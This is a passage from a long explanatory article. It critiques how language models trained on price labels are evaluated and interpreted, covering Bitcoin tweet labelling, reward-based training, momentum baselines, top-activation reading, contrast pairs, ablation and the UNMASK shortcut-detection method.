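where Fᵤ and Fₗ set how far away the barriers are. Suppose that Bitcoin costs $10,000, σ is 3%, both factors are 2 and the time limit is ten days. The barriers are then $10,600 and $9,400. The price drops to $9,500 on day three, recovers to $10,400 on day five and reaches $10,600 on day six. It has touched the upper barrier first, so the label is "Bullish". A slightly deeper drop on day three, to $9,400, would have made it "Bearish", whatever happened afterwards. If the price had touched neither barrier within ten days, the label would have been "Neutral". A new window then opens at the new price.

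Moradi-Kamali and colleagues reset the factors and the time limit every six months to the values that would have given the highest risk-adjusted return from trading on the labels. The same price path could therefore be labeled bullish in June and neutral in July.

All tweets in a window appear to share its label. In the example, a tweet on day five saying that Bitcoin has bounced back from $9,500 gets the label "Bullish", although most of the rise has already happened. The tweet describes the recent trend, which is part of the label, without expressing an opinion about Bitcoin. Moradi-Kamali and colleagues describe the method as "becoming more reliable as the window progresses".

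### From 44% to 90%

The main dataset has about 60,000 tweets from 2020, split evenly among the three labels, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. A second set has about 40,000 tweets connected with major Bitcoin events in other years between 2015 and 2023.

| Model | Input | 2020 tweets | Event tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | tweet | 33.3% | 32.8% |
| CryptoBERT | tweet | 33.3% | 28.2% |
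| CryptoBERT, fine-tuned on price labels | tweet | 44.1% | 35.3% |
| The same, with market context | tweet, previous label, two price indicators | 89.6% | 81.0% |
| The same, with market context and date | all of these and the date | 86.5% | 71.2% |

Moradi-Kamali and colleagues report 89.6% accuracy on the event set in their abstract, but their results table lists 81.0% for that set and 89.6% for the 2020 tweets.

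They take the failure of the first two models as evidence that human sentiment labels miss what moves the market. A simpler explanation for FinBERT's failure is that it probably put nearly all the tweets into one class. Its F1 score on the 2020 tweets was 17.2 out of 100, and a model that gave every tweet the same label would score 16.7. This test therefore gives little evidence about whether the attitude in a tweet predicts the price of Bitcoin.

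Fine-tuning on tweets alone gained 11 points in 2020, but little of this gain carried over to other years. On the event tweets, the model correctly identified an average of 35.8% of each class, compared with 33.3% for guessing. It may have learned the topics of 2020, much as Birbeck and Cliff's classifier may have learned those of 2015 and 2016.

The large improvement came when Moradi-Kamali and colleagues added market context, a short description in front of each tweet such as "Previous Label: bullish, ROC: neutral, RSI: bearish". ROC, the rate of change, measures how far the price has moved over a recent period. RSI, the relative strength index, compares the size of recent rises and falls. All three items come from prices, not from the tweet's text.

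### Removing the previous label

To find out what each item contributed, Moradi-Kamali and colleagues ran an ablation, removing one item at a time and measuring the accuracy again.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tweet and all three items | 89.6% |
| Without RSI | 79.0% |
| Without ROC | 78.8% |
| Without the previous label | 43.6% |
| Tweet alone, separately trained model | 44.1% |

Without the previous label, the model did no better than the one given only the tweet, so almost all of the gain from market context depends on that label. The indicators add about ten points, but only when the previous label is present.

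Moradi-Kamali and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the model after each removal. If they did not, some of the drop in accuracy could come from the unfamiliar prompt format. But the separate model in the last row was trained without any context and reached almost the same accuracy, so the format can't explain much of the drop.

Moradi-Kamali and colleagues do not report a test with the tweet removed. If the three price items alone reached 85% accuracy, the tweets would be adding very little, but if they reached only 55%, the model would be gaining a great deal from combining the tweet with the context. They also do not report the accuracy of simply repeating the previous label.

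It is also puzzling that the previous label helps so much. The paper describes it as the trend of the previous window and gives its correlation with the current trend as 0.26. If the three labels were equally common, and a change was equally likely to lead to either of the other two labels, the label would repeat about 51% of the time. More complicated patterns could make it a better predictor, but 89.6% is far above 51%.

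The result would be easier to understand if the item held the previous *day's* label. Windows last several days, so yesterday and today usually fall in the same one. If windows average five days, yesterday's label would match today's at least 80% of the time. This would be a serious leak, because nobody knows a window's label until the window closes. However, the correlation would then be about 0.7 or more, which contradicts the published 0.26. The published description is unclear about whether the previous label could reveal the current one. Anyone with the data could check how often the two labels match and whether the previous label changes within a window.

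Another possible explanation is that the model memorised the windows of 2020, since there are at most 183 if each lasts at least two days. Moradi-Kamali and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping tweets from around the same time together when they divided the data. Memorising can't explain the 81.0% on the event tweets, which come from other years. But it might explain why adding the date made the model worse on those tweets, because dates from 2020 help to identify windows in that year and are useless for other years.

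The daily results are much weaker. When Moradi-Kamali and colleagues combined each day's tweets into one prediction, the context model was right 53.5% of the time by majority vote and 57.9% by averaging. Two models that used only market data reached 52.9% and 54.3%. All tweets from one day have the same previous label, so combining them should not cause a 30-point drop, which Moradi-Kamali and colleagues do not explain. In this comparison, the only one with models that used no text, the tweets gave an advantage of at most five points.

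The trading results do not resolve this either. The highest Sharpe ratio, 5.07, is for 2017 to 2018, before the year the training tweets came from. Only one test month, January 2021, came after the training period. The strategies did well that month, but Bitcoin was rising, and a model that followed the previous trend could have done well too.

### The tweet containing "downward"

Moradi-Kamali and colleagues considered the possibility that their model relied too heavily on the context and concluded that it did not. They based this on SHAP, a method that divides a single prediction among the parts of the input. SHAP adapts a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who contributed to it jointly. For each part i, it averages the change in the score when i joins every possible set S of the other parts:

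φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, and f(S) is the model's score when only the parts in S are present. The factor in front gives equal weight to every order in which the parts could be added.

Suppose a model's probability of "Bearish" depends on two parts, a bullish previous label and the word "downward":

| Parts present | Probability of "Bearish" |
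|---|---|
| Neither | 0.33 |
| Previous label only | 0.10 |
| "Downward" only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.55 |

"Downward" adds 0.27 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.36. The previous label subtracts 0.23 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, for an average of −0.14. The two SHAP values add up to 0.22, the difference between 0.33 and 0.55. Long texts have too many combinations to try, so programs estimate the values from a sample.

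Moradi-Kamali and colleagues report that they analysed a diverse range of tweets in this way and found that many different words contributed. In the one example they show, the previous label was bullish but the model predicted "Bearish", which they attribute mainly to the word "downward". The figure's caption instead emphasises the effect of the RSI, which is part of the context.

Even on the first reading, the example is weak evidence. When the model's prediction differs from the previous label, something else must have outweighed that label, so one such tweet can't show how often the label determines the prediction. The SHAP and ablation results could both be right, because the model may respond to words in many tweets and still get most of its accuracy from the previous label. A more useful summary would compare the label's average SHAP value across all the tweets with that of the tweets'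 own words.

"Downward" is also an odd choice of evidence that the model uses more than past prices, because people who write it about Bitcoin are often describing what the price has just done. The model could therefore use the tweet and still rely on the price trend, as it would with "tumble" in a newswire.

### Rewards in place of labels

Newer systems train on prices by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a reward for each. Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026), in *FinSMART*, apply this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta. The model reads a news article and answers positive, negative or neutral, which they call its sentiment prediction. The reward depends on the share price on the day of publication:

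| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct direction | +2.0 |
| Correct "neutral" | +0.1 |
| Opposite direction | −1.5 |
| Any other mistake | −1.0 |

The correct label is "positive" if the share rose and beat the S&P 500 by more than half a percentage point, "negative" in the reverse case, and "neutral" on all other days.

If an article gives no hint about the price, similar articles might appear on positive days 30% of the time, on negative days 30% of the time and on neutral days 40% of the time. Answering "neutral" would then earn an average reward of 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 1.0, or −0.56, while answering "positive" would earn 0.3 × 2.0 − 0.3 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.0, or −0.25. The model does better by choosing a direction, even if the article is a dry announcement that any reader would call neutral. Iacovides and colleagues made the rewards uneven to stop the model from defaulting to "neutral" whenever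 the market was hard to predict. That makes sense for trading, but it trains the model to assign a direction to texts that have none.

Two other parts of the design keep the model closer to ordinary sentiment. Iacovides and colleagues discard articles for which the original Llama model's most likely answer is not one of the three labels, and they penalise the trained model for moving too far from the original. The trained model may therefore still partly reflect what the original classified as favourable.

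Using the publication day's price brings back the problem with "plunge" and "tumble", since an evening article may describe a fall that already happened that day. Iacovides and colleagues acknowledge that the reward uses same-day market information, but argue that it is meant to provide a clear training signal, not to simulate trading.

### Comparing with the price trend

Articles and posts often mention recent prices, so a text model can learn the price trend without receiving any price data. Suppose 1,000 articles were published after a week in which the share rose and 1,000 after a week in which it fell, and that trends continue 55% of the time. The word "surge" appears in 600 articles in the first group and 100 in the second.

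Of the 700 articles with "surge", 375 (53.6%) precede another rise. Of the 1,300 without it, 675 (51.9%) precede a fall. A model that predicts a rise whenever an article contains "surge", and a fall otherwise, is right 1,050 times, or 52.5%. A rule that ignores the text and predicts that the trend will continue is right 1,100 times, or 55%. The word helped only because it was an imperfect record of the previous week's price movement. The model's designers might still conclude that it has learned to trade on sentiment, because it does better than chance and its top-scoring articles sound enthusiastic.

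*The New Quant*, a survey of language models in trading (Fu, 2025), therefore recommends comparing these models with simple rules and price trends, so that researchers do not overstate what the language adds.

Guo and colleagues made such a comparison. Their AURA models use tools to look up share prices, technical indicators, market rankings and news, and then forecast a share's return over a period of one to 126 trading days. They call the output a forecast, not sentiment. A forecast p of an actual return y scores zero if it has the wrong direction, and otherwise

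100 × 2 min(|p|, |y|) / (|p| + |y|)

A forecast of a 3% gain therefore scores 75 if the share rises 5%. The models were trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, with this score as the main reward.

On the test cases that Guo and colleagues had selected as predictable, training raised the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, from 24.0 to 47.0. The simple trend-following rule, known as momentum, scored 42.0. The picture changed when they used all 412 candidate cases from March to June 2026, including the 130 they had selected:

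| Forecaster | Score on all 412 cases |
|---|---|
| AURA, 30 billion parameters | 35.17 |
| Momentum rule | 28.33 |
| GPT-5.6 | 26.55 |
| AURA, 8 billion parameters | 25.91 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 25.25 |
| GLM-5.3 | 19.27 |

The smaller AURA model and all three general-purpose models did worse than a rule that uses no text. The rule's own score may not reflect much information about individual shares. Guo and colleagues shuffled the smaller model's forecasts among the selected cases with the same forecast period, so that each share got another share's forecast, and the score was still 28.3. These cases differ from the ones used to score the rule, but the result suggests that forecasts of a sensible size can score in the high twenties with almost no information about the particular share.

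The larger AURA model beat the momentum rule by almost seven points, so it had learned more than that rule. It may not have learned this from the news, because it could also look up indicators, rankings and the state of the wider market. Guo and colleagues tested the role of news only for the smaller model, on the selected cases. Without news, its score fell from 47.0 to 44.3, still above the momentum rule. News therefore accounted for 2.7 of the 23 points the model had gained in training.

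## Reading the inputs a model scores highest

Removing the news from the smaller AURA model's inputs showed how much the articles contributed, but not which wording mattered. The simplest way to look for that wording is to read the texts a model scores highest. This takes an afternoon and doesn't require access to the model's internals. It can reveal that a "sentiment" score tracks something else, but a reader who stops at the top of the list can also come away convinced that a wrong label is right.

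### The procedure

Suppose researchers have trained a model on price-labelled posts and want to know what its score measures. They could proceed as follows:

1. Score held-out texts, preferably from a later period than the training data. A model may give training texts extreme scores because it has memorised them.
2. Remove near-duplicates, keeping one copy of each. Otherwise a promoter who posted the same message forty times could fill the top of the list.
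3. Draw texts from the top, the bottom and several bands in between, and add a random sample of the whole collection.
4. Shuffle the texts and hide their scores.
5. Ask at least two people to code every text for the same properties, such as whether it is favourable, states a purchase, reports a company event or describes a past price movement.
6. Compare how often each property occurs in each band with how often it occurs in the random sample.

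The list of properties usually comes from a first, informal reading. The coders should then work on texts that weren't in that reading, because a description will nearly always fit the examples it was based on.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar method for internal features, which are recurring patterns in a language model's activity that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, separates out. One language model wrote a description of each feature from up to ten of the texts that activated it most, plus five from each quarter of its active range. A different model then used the description to predict which passages in separate articles would activate the feature. A harder version of the test used passages that activated a similar feature but not the one described, which a vague description would wrongly include.

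Coders also need to read whole texts rather than excerpts. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool that shows the snippets with the highest activations. Five doctoral students tried it, and some could not tell from the snippets what an internal feature represented. Pasting a snippet back into the tool could also produce different activations, because words outside the snippet had contributed to the original ones.

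### Applying it to the 1,000 posts

In the constructed example, the 400 posts that state a purchase get the higher of the model's two scores. Coding every post for both properties gives these frequencies:

| Property | All 1,000 posts | Top 400 | Bottom 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| States a purchase | 40% | 100% | 0% |

A reader who expects to find sentiment in the top posts would find it on a quick read. Among ten of those posts, at least seven will be favourable about 78% of the time. But this would also happen 38% of the time with ten posts drawn at random from the whole collection, so the result means little without a random sample for comparison. Even with one, the reader would see that favourable posts are more common at the top and might conclude that "sentiment" is the right name for the score.

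Sorting the posts by both properties shows why it is wrong:

| Post | Number | Expected if the score measures attitude | Expected if it measures purchase statements | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, purchase | 300 | high | high | 0.60 |
| Favourable, no purchase | 300 | high | low | 0.45 |
| Not favourable, purchase | 100 | low | high | 0.60 |
| Not favourable, no purchase | 300 | low | low | 0.45 |

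Both descriptions predict the same score for 600 of the posts, so a reader can only choose between the descriptions by looking for cases where they disagree. They disagree on the other 400 posts, and there the score always follows the purchase statement.

On average, two or three of every ten top-scoring posts will be neutral or unfavourable. The reader may dismiss these as mistakes by the model, although they are the most useful posts on the page. The 300 favourable posts without a purchase are all at the bottom, so someone who reads only the top posts will not see them.

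*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of studies that ask people whether a description fits the top inputs. Such studies ignore inputs that fit the description but get low scores. The paper recommends measuring the correlation, over all inputs, between whether an input fits the description and its score. In the constructed example, this correlation is 0.25 for "favourable" and 1 for "states a purchase".

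In a real collection, the decisive posts may be rare. If only five of the 305 top posts were not favourable, a reader who sampled ten at random would miss all five about 85% of the time. Searching for "bought" among the unfavourable posts would find them faster. If the collection has none, the researchers have to write some, which is the purpose of contrast pairs.

Even "states a purchase" is only the best description so far. If everyone who reports a purchase also gives a number of shares, the model could be responding to the number. To check, the reader would need to see how the model scores purchase statements without numbers, and numbers without purchases.

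### One direction, several descriptions

The top posts in the constructed example share the property that determines the score. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that people who read top-scoring sentences also found convincing patterns, but the patterns differed depending on which collection of text the sentences came from.

BERT represents each sentence as 768 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues called each number a neuron and wanted to know whether it stood for a concept. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model without fine-tuning it, and listed the ten sentences with the highest values for a given neuron. The sentences came from questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

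For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with dates and described historical events. In the top sentences from the novels, characters took out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported answer about what the neuron responds to.

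To see how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. Some sets contained the sentences that scored highest on a neuron, some contained those that scored highest on a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of the 768 numbers), and some contained random sentences. The annotators knew which collection each set came from, but not how its sentences were chosen.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
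|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the study gives no confidence intervals. The counts imply 95% intervals of roughly 61–91% for neurons and 6–31% for random sentences, so chance does not explain the gap. The top sentences did resemble each other. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron represents a concept. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

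Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, and each collection covers only a small part of the language, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be similar, and a reader notices what they share. Unusual sentences also reach the extremes more often. In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the unusual sentences.

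Counting words across the whole range of activations gave more reliable results. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five bands by activation and checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single collection, 23–30% of word–neuron pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce across all four, so some directions have a stable connection with particular words, but most trends appeared in only one or a few collections.

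Training ties a market-trained score to price movements, unlike a random direction, but its top texts can mislead in the same way. If all the test posts come from r/wallstreetbets in early 2021, the top posts will probably be about GameStop, whatever the model responds to. Reading the top texts from a second collection would help to separate what the model responds to from what the first collection is mostly about.

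Another check is to train the same model on price labels shuffled between whole days, as suggested above for "timcook", and read its top texts. If readers find equally clear patterns in them, the patterns in the original model's top texts are weak evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for comparing results with explicit alternatives because several methods of explaining models give plausible results even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scan study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social images in a dead salmon.

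### The sentiment neuron

Tests can also support, at least partly, a name chosen after inspection. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then trained a simple classifier on the units to tell positive reviews from negative ones. One unit stood out, and a plot of its values for film reviews showed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. They called this unit the sentiment unit.

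Unlike the designers of many market-trained scores, Radford and colleagues could check the unit's name against human labels. A cut-off on this one unit classified 92.30% of the film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. They also fixed the unit at a high or low value while the network generated reviews, and the reviews were mostly positive or negative to match. They concluded that the unit contained almost all the network's information about sentiment.

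*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested that conclusion by training new classifiers with and without the unit. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units available to the classifier | Film-review sentences | Short film reviews | Product reviews | Full-length film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
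| All except the sentiment unit | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |

The name "sentiment unit" is fairly accurate, since the unit alone agrees with human labels 85–91% of the time. But removing it lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the claim that it contains nearly all the information is not justified. Classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone, although they had a hundred times as many inputs.

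Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every film-review sentence, and the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.2%. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on full-length reviews, but ten reduced it to about 50%. The classifier used the network's state after the last character, which depends heavily on how a text ends. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged the units over the whole text instead, accuracy on the sentences with "Wonderful" added was 89.1%.

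Reading the top-scoring reviews would probably not have exposed this weakness. Very favourable reviews are usually favourable throughout, so "favourable overall" and "favourable at the end" describe the same texts.

### Extreme and ordinary scores

The highest-scoring texts may have little in common with those in the middle, where most scores lie. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from an image model. Pictures that moderately activated one internal feature showed green surfaces and white lines, like those of a tennis court, often with no ball. Pictures that strongly activated it always showed a tennis ball, sometimes against other backgrounds. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would conclude that the feature detects tennis balls and overlook its response to court-like scenes.

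Sometimes the description fits almost none of the inputs that activate a feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that an internal feature described as references to climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The description may fit the feature's strongest activations, but it can't fit most of the others, because most text is not about climate change.

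Oikarinen and colleagues measured how much this matters for 200 neurons in two image models. Paid raters judged whether pictures matched descriptions from five automatic methods. Even the best method's descriptions correlated only weakly with the neurons' activations, averaging 0.19, compared with 0.12 to 0.16 for the others. The best method was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains its lead and that methods based on top inputs produce overly specific descriptions, but the methods also differed in other ways.

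How much middling scores from a market-trained model matter depends on how the scores are used. The simulated SESTM trader traded only shares with extreme scores, so middling scores did not affect its results. They do affect a daily sentiment index that averages every post. Suppose 1% of posts score 0.90 because they report takeover bids, while the other 99% average 0.50 for reasons that can't be learned from the top posts. If the share of takeover posts doubles, the index rises by only 0.004. If the average for the other posts rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the index rises by almost 0.10. Someone who read only the top posts would think the index tracked takeovers, even though takeovers would explain very little of its movement.

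Results can also depend on which examples the researchers draw. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), one language model described internal features from examples, and another scored how well each description predicted the feature's activity. The researchers then repeated the process with new random draws of examples. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten top-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. The descriptions stayed similar, so comparing their wording would not have revealed that the rankings had changed.

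Some of this instability may arise because many internal features were about equally easy to describe, so small errors would reorder them. The instability is still a good reason to distrust a single draw. Someone studying a market-trained score can take fresh texts from each band and ask a second reader to describe them.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) adds an easy control. The study used video clips to test descriptions of internal features in robot-control models, then swapped the descriptions and tested them again. The correct descriptions did better in 11 of 12 cases. But one correct description scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the swapped descriptions scored 0.92 for the same feature. The correct description was accurate but not specific, because several features in that task responded to a robot carrying something. "Favourable" has the same weakness in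 the constructed example, since it also fits most posts in the collection. The study presents its individual descriptions as hypotheses, but the method as sound on average.

### What readers expect to see

People differ greatly in how readily they find patterns. One annotator in the BERT study reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another reported 40 in 25 sets. Annotators also found a pattern in 19 of their 58 readings of sets of random sentences. They had no particular answer in mind, so a designer who has already called a score "sentiment" will find it even easier to notice enthusiasm in the top posts and overlook that they all mention a purchase.

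Hiding the scores helps, but coders can still guess which posts scored highest if someone has told them what the model is supposed to measure. They should therefore describe the texts before they hear the proposed name. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking automatic descriptions that follows this order. Users first work out what the examples have in common and then judge whether the descriptions match. The tool also compares descriptions from several language models, but Kim and colleagues warn that agreement between models may reflect shared biases.

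Replacing human coders with a language model does not remove the risk of finding patterns that aren't there. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people and language models on two tasks about judging correlations and one about conspiracy beliefs. Most of the models reported non-existent patterns more strongly than the people did. Coding posts is a different task, so the result may not apply, but a language model that codes top-scoring posts should also code the random sample.

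Another option is to fix the possible feature names in advance. Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, chose 46 economic topics, such as monetary policy and risk aversion. They had a language model write texts about each topic and assigned internal features to the topics whose texts activated them most strongly and selectively. This labelled 7,278 of 131,072 features. As a check, they increased the activity of each topic's features while asking the model to name three financial concepts. Strengthening the "Derivatives" features, for example, produced words such as "option" and "straddle".

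A fixed list of topics prevents researchers from inventing a name to suit the top examples, but it also limits what they can discover. If the list includes sentiment but not purchase intent, researchers must either put a feature that responds to statements about purchases under the nearest topic or leave it out.

### Features chosen because their examples fit

Researchers can also use the top examples to decide which internal features to report. Chen, Liu and colleagues did this in *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) with a model that reads price charts instead of text. The model finds the 1,000 historical charts most similar to a share's last 20 days of trading and predicts the share's return from what happened after those charts. The researchers trained it on returns so that charts with similar outcomes would count as similar.

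To explain the model's predictions, the researchers separated its activity into 16,384 internal features and picked the 100 most important for predicting returns. They looked at charts from the top 5% of each feature's activations and kept the feature only if those charts consistently looked alike. They grouped the 30 features that passed into 11 "visual states" with names such as "Isolated Upward Spike" and "High-Volatility Range".

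Chen and colleagues describe this selection openly, and it makes sense for finding internal features that people can understand. But they included only features whose top charts were recognisable, so those charts cannot show that the model mostly relies on recognisable patterns. Seventy of the 100 most important features failed the test. The names of the 30 that passed still come from their strongest activations.

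The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with 11 patterns already named in earlier research, such as "Up Momentum", and collecting 50 real charts of each. They looked for internal features that consistently responded to those charts, then for each pattern kept the one whose own top charts best reproduced it. They found a match for all 11, which is less impressive given that the search always keeps the best-looking of 16,384 candidates. Five of the 11 matching features had also passed the first selection, far more than chance would produce. But both selections favour features with uniform top charts, so some agreement was likely.

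Other tests show that the chosen features affect the predictions. When the researchers shifted each current chart's representation away from "High-Volatility Range", the trading strategy's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.37 to 2.32. In a similar test, the features matched to named patterns had a smaller average effect than those chosen for their importance to returns. These tests don't show that the names are right, since the Sharpe ratio would have fallen just as far whatever the features were called.

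The same could happen with a text model. A designer could search thousands of internal features for one whose highest-scoring posts sound enthusiastic and present it as the model's sentiment feature. The search would probably succeed even if that feature had little influence on the price predictions. To make the result informative, the designer would need to set the selection rule before reading any posts and report how many features failed it. They would also need to test the "sentiment" label on new posts, including enthusiastic ones that score low on the feature.

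## Testing whether the model relies on the suspected feature

A pattern among top-scoring inputs is only a hypothesis about the model, because a feature can be common there without affecting the score, as favourable attitudes were in the constructed example. To find out which feature the model uses, researchers have to change one feature while keeping the other fixed, or study posts that have one without the other.

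### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts that differ in only one property. The first two pairs below change purchase intent and keep attitude fixed, and the last two do the reverse. The scores come from the constructed model.

| What changes | First version | Second version | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | "Acme's new phone is excellent. Bought 50 shares this morning." | "Acme's new phone is excellent. Read 50 reviews this morning." | 0.60 and 0.45 |
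| Purchase | "Acme's managers are hopeless. I'm buying more shares tomorrow." | "Acme's managers are hopeless. I'm reading more reports tomorrow." | 0.60 and 0.45 |
| Attitude | "Bought 50 Acme shares this morning. Brilliantly run company." | "Bought 50 Acme shares this morning. Terribly run company." | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Attitude | "Not buying Acme shares. Its products are superb." | "Not buying Acme shares. Its products are dreadful." | 0.45 and 0.45 |

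A measure of attitude would do the opposite, with no difference in the first two pairs and a large one in the last two.

Both versions of the first pair contain a number and a time, so neither can explain the difference in scores. The last pair contains the word "buying" without any intention to buy, so high scores there would suggest that the model reacts to the word rather than the intention. Some readers might take "bought 50 shares" as mild praise, so researchers should ask people who don't know the purpose of the test to rate both versions of each pair for attitude, and drop the pairs whose ratings differ.

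Real models respond slightly to almost any edit, so a single pair is weak evidence. A better test uses a few hundred pairs based on real posts and includes some irrelevant edits, such as changing "this morning" to "yesterday". If purchase edits move the score by 0.10 on average and irrelevant ones by 0.01, the model is responding to purchase statements. This doesn't show how much purchase statements affect scores overall, because a model can react strongly to a phrase that hardly anyone uses.

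### UNMASK: from association to use

UNMASK, the method that Ravuru and Srivastava used to test BERT and RoBERTa, automates both the search for suspect features and the writing of contrast pairs. Its main dataset, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs. The label records whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The method has six steps:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
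2. Another language model checks the code on real examples and sends faulty code back for rewriting. The program also merges patterns that are nearly the same.
3. A statistical test looks for patterns that occur with one label more often than chance would explain. Each pattern has to pass on one part of the data and again on another.
4. The program picks out examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. If the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often there than on examples without the pattern, the pattern stays in.
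5. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code from step 1 confirms that the pattern has gone, and a model from another company, Qwen3-32B, checks that the label still holds.
6. The program compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

The classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average Δp is significantly below zero and the drop is larger than a set minimum, which was 0.03 for MNLI.

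Ten MNLI patterns remained after the third step. They included word overlap between the two sentences, which was associated with "implies", and negation in the second sentence, which was associated with "contradicts". One of the ten, "always" or "every" in the first sentence combined with "never" or "no" in the second, failed the later tests for both models, even though the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when it was present. BERT used three contradiction patterns that RoBERTa did not. Studying the training data alone would not have revealed this difference, because both models had learned from the same examples.

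Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the method on two collections of film reviews with sentiment labels, where they expected to find no shortcuts. In each collection, ten word patterns were strongly associated with the label, with an average odds ratio of about five. Thirteen of the 20 were common enough to test, and BERT relied on none of them. Removing one lowered the probability by less than 0.01 on average.

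The result suggests only that BERT does not depend on one particular word for praise when another is available. BERT may still use words like "excellent", because the edits had to preserve the review's sentiment and GPT-4o would probably have replaced "excellent" with something like "superb".

What the test can show therefore depends on what the edit holds fixed. A checker can confirm that an edited review is still positive, but nobody knows how the price would have moved after a differently worded post. For price-labelled text, researchers would have to hold attitude fixed instead, as in the first two pairs above.

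Some edits may also change the correct label. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept it. If the other six changed it, and the classifier rightly lowered its probability by 0.8 on each, the average would fall by 0.048. That is more than the minimum of 0.03, and it could happen even with a classifier that ignored the pattern. Effects close to the minimum therefore need checking by hand.

When several suspect patterns occur in one text, UNMASK normally removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of each pattern. It also finds only patterns that fit into a line of code, such as "bought" followed by a number of shares, so it would miss sarcasm.

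### Removing a feature

Just as the test of the Bitcoin model removed the previous label, an ablation can remove a feature of the wording from every text. The result depends on whether researchers retrain the model after the removal. In the constructed example, the two versions give these accuracies:

| Removed from every post | Original model | New model trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 57% |
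| Purchase statements | 49% | 52% |
| Expressions of attitude | 57% | 57% |

Without purchase statements, the original model scores every post 0.45 and always predicts a fall, which is right 49% of the time. The new model reaches 52% because it learns to use attitude instead. The middle column shows what the original model relies on, and the right-hand column shows how well the remaining text can predict the price. Someone who saw only the 52% might wrongly conclude that the original model had been using attitude too.

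Ablation can miss a feature the model relies on if another feature carries the same information. If everyone who states a purchase also adds a rocket emoji, and either one alone has the full effect on the model's score, removing only the statements won't change the score. Researchers would have to remove both to see the effect.

### Retraining on balanced data

Balancing the training data removes the correlation between a feature and the label. In the constructed example, 240 posts with a purchase statement preceded a rise and 160 preceded a fall. Among the other posts, 270 preceded a rise and 330 a fall. Taking 160 posts at random from each of these four groups gives 640 posts in which purchase statements no longer predict the price.

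A model trained on those posts would be about 50% accurate, because on average 200 of the 320 posts before a rise would be favourable, and so would 200 of the 320 before a fall. If a real model still did better than chance after balancing, something else in the text would have to be predicting the price. That need not be sentiment, because balancing removes one proxy but the labels still record price movements.

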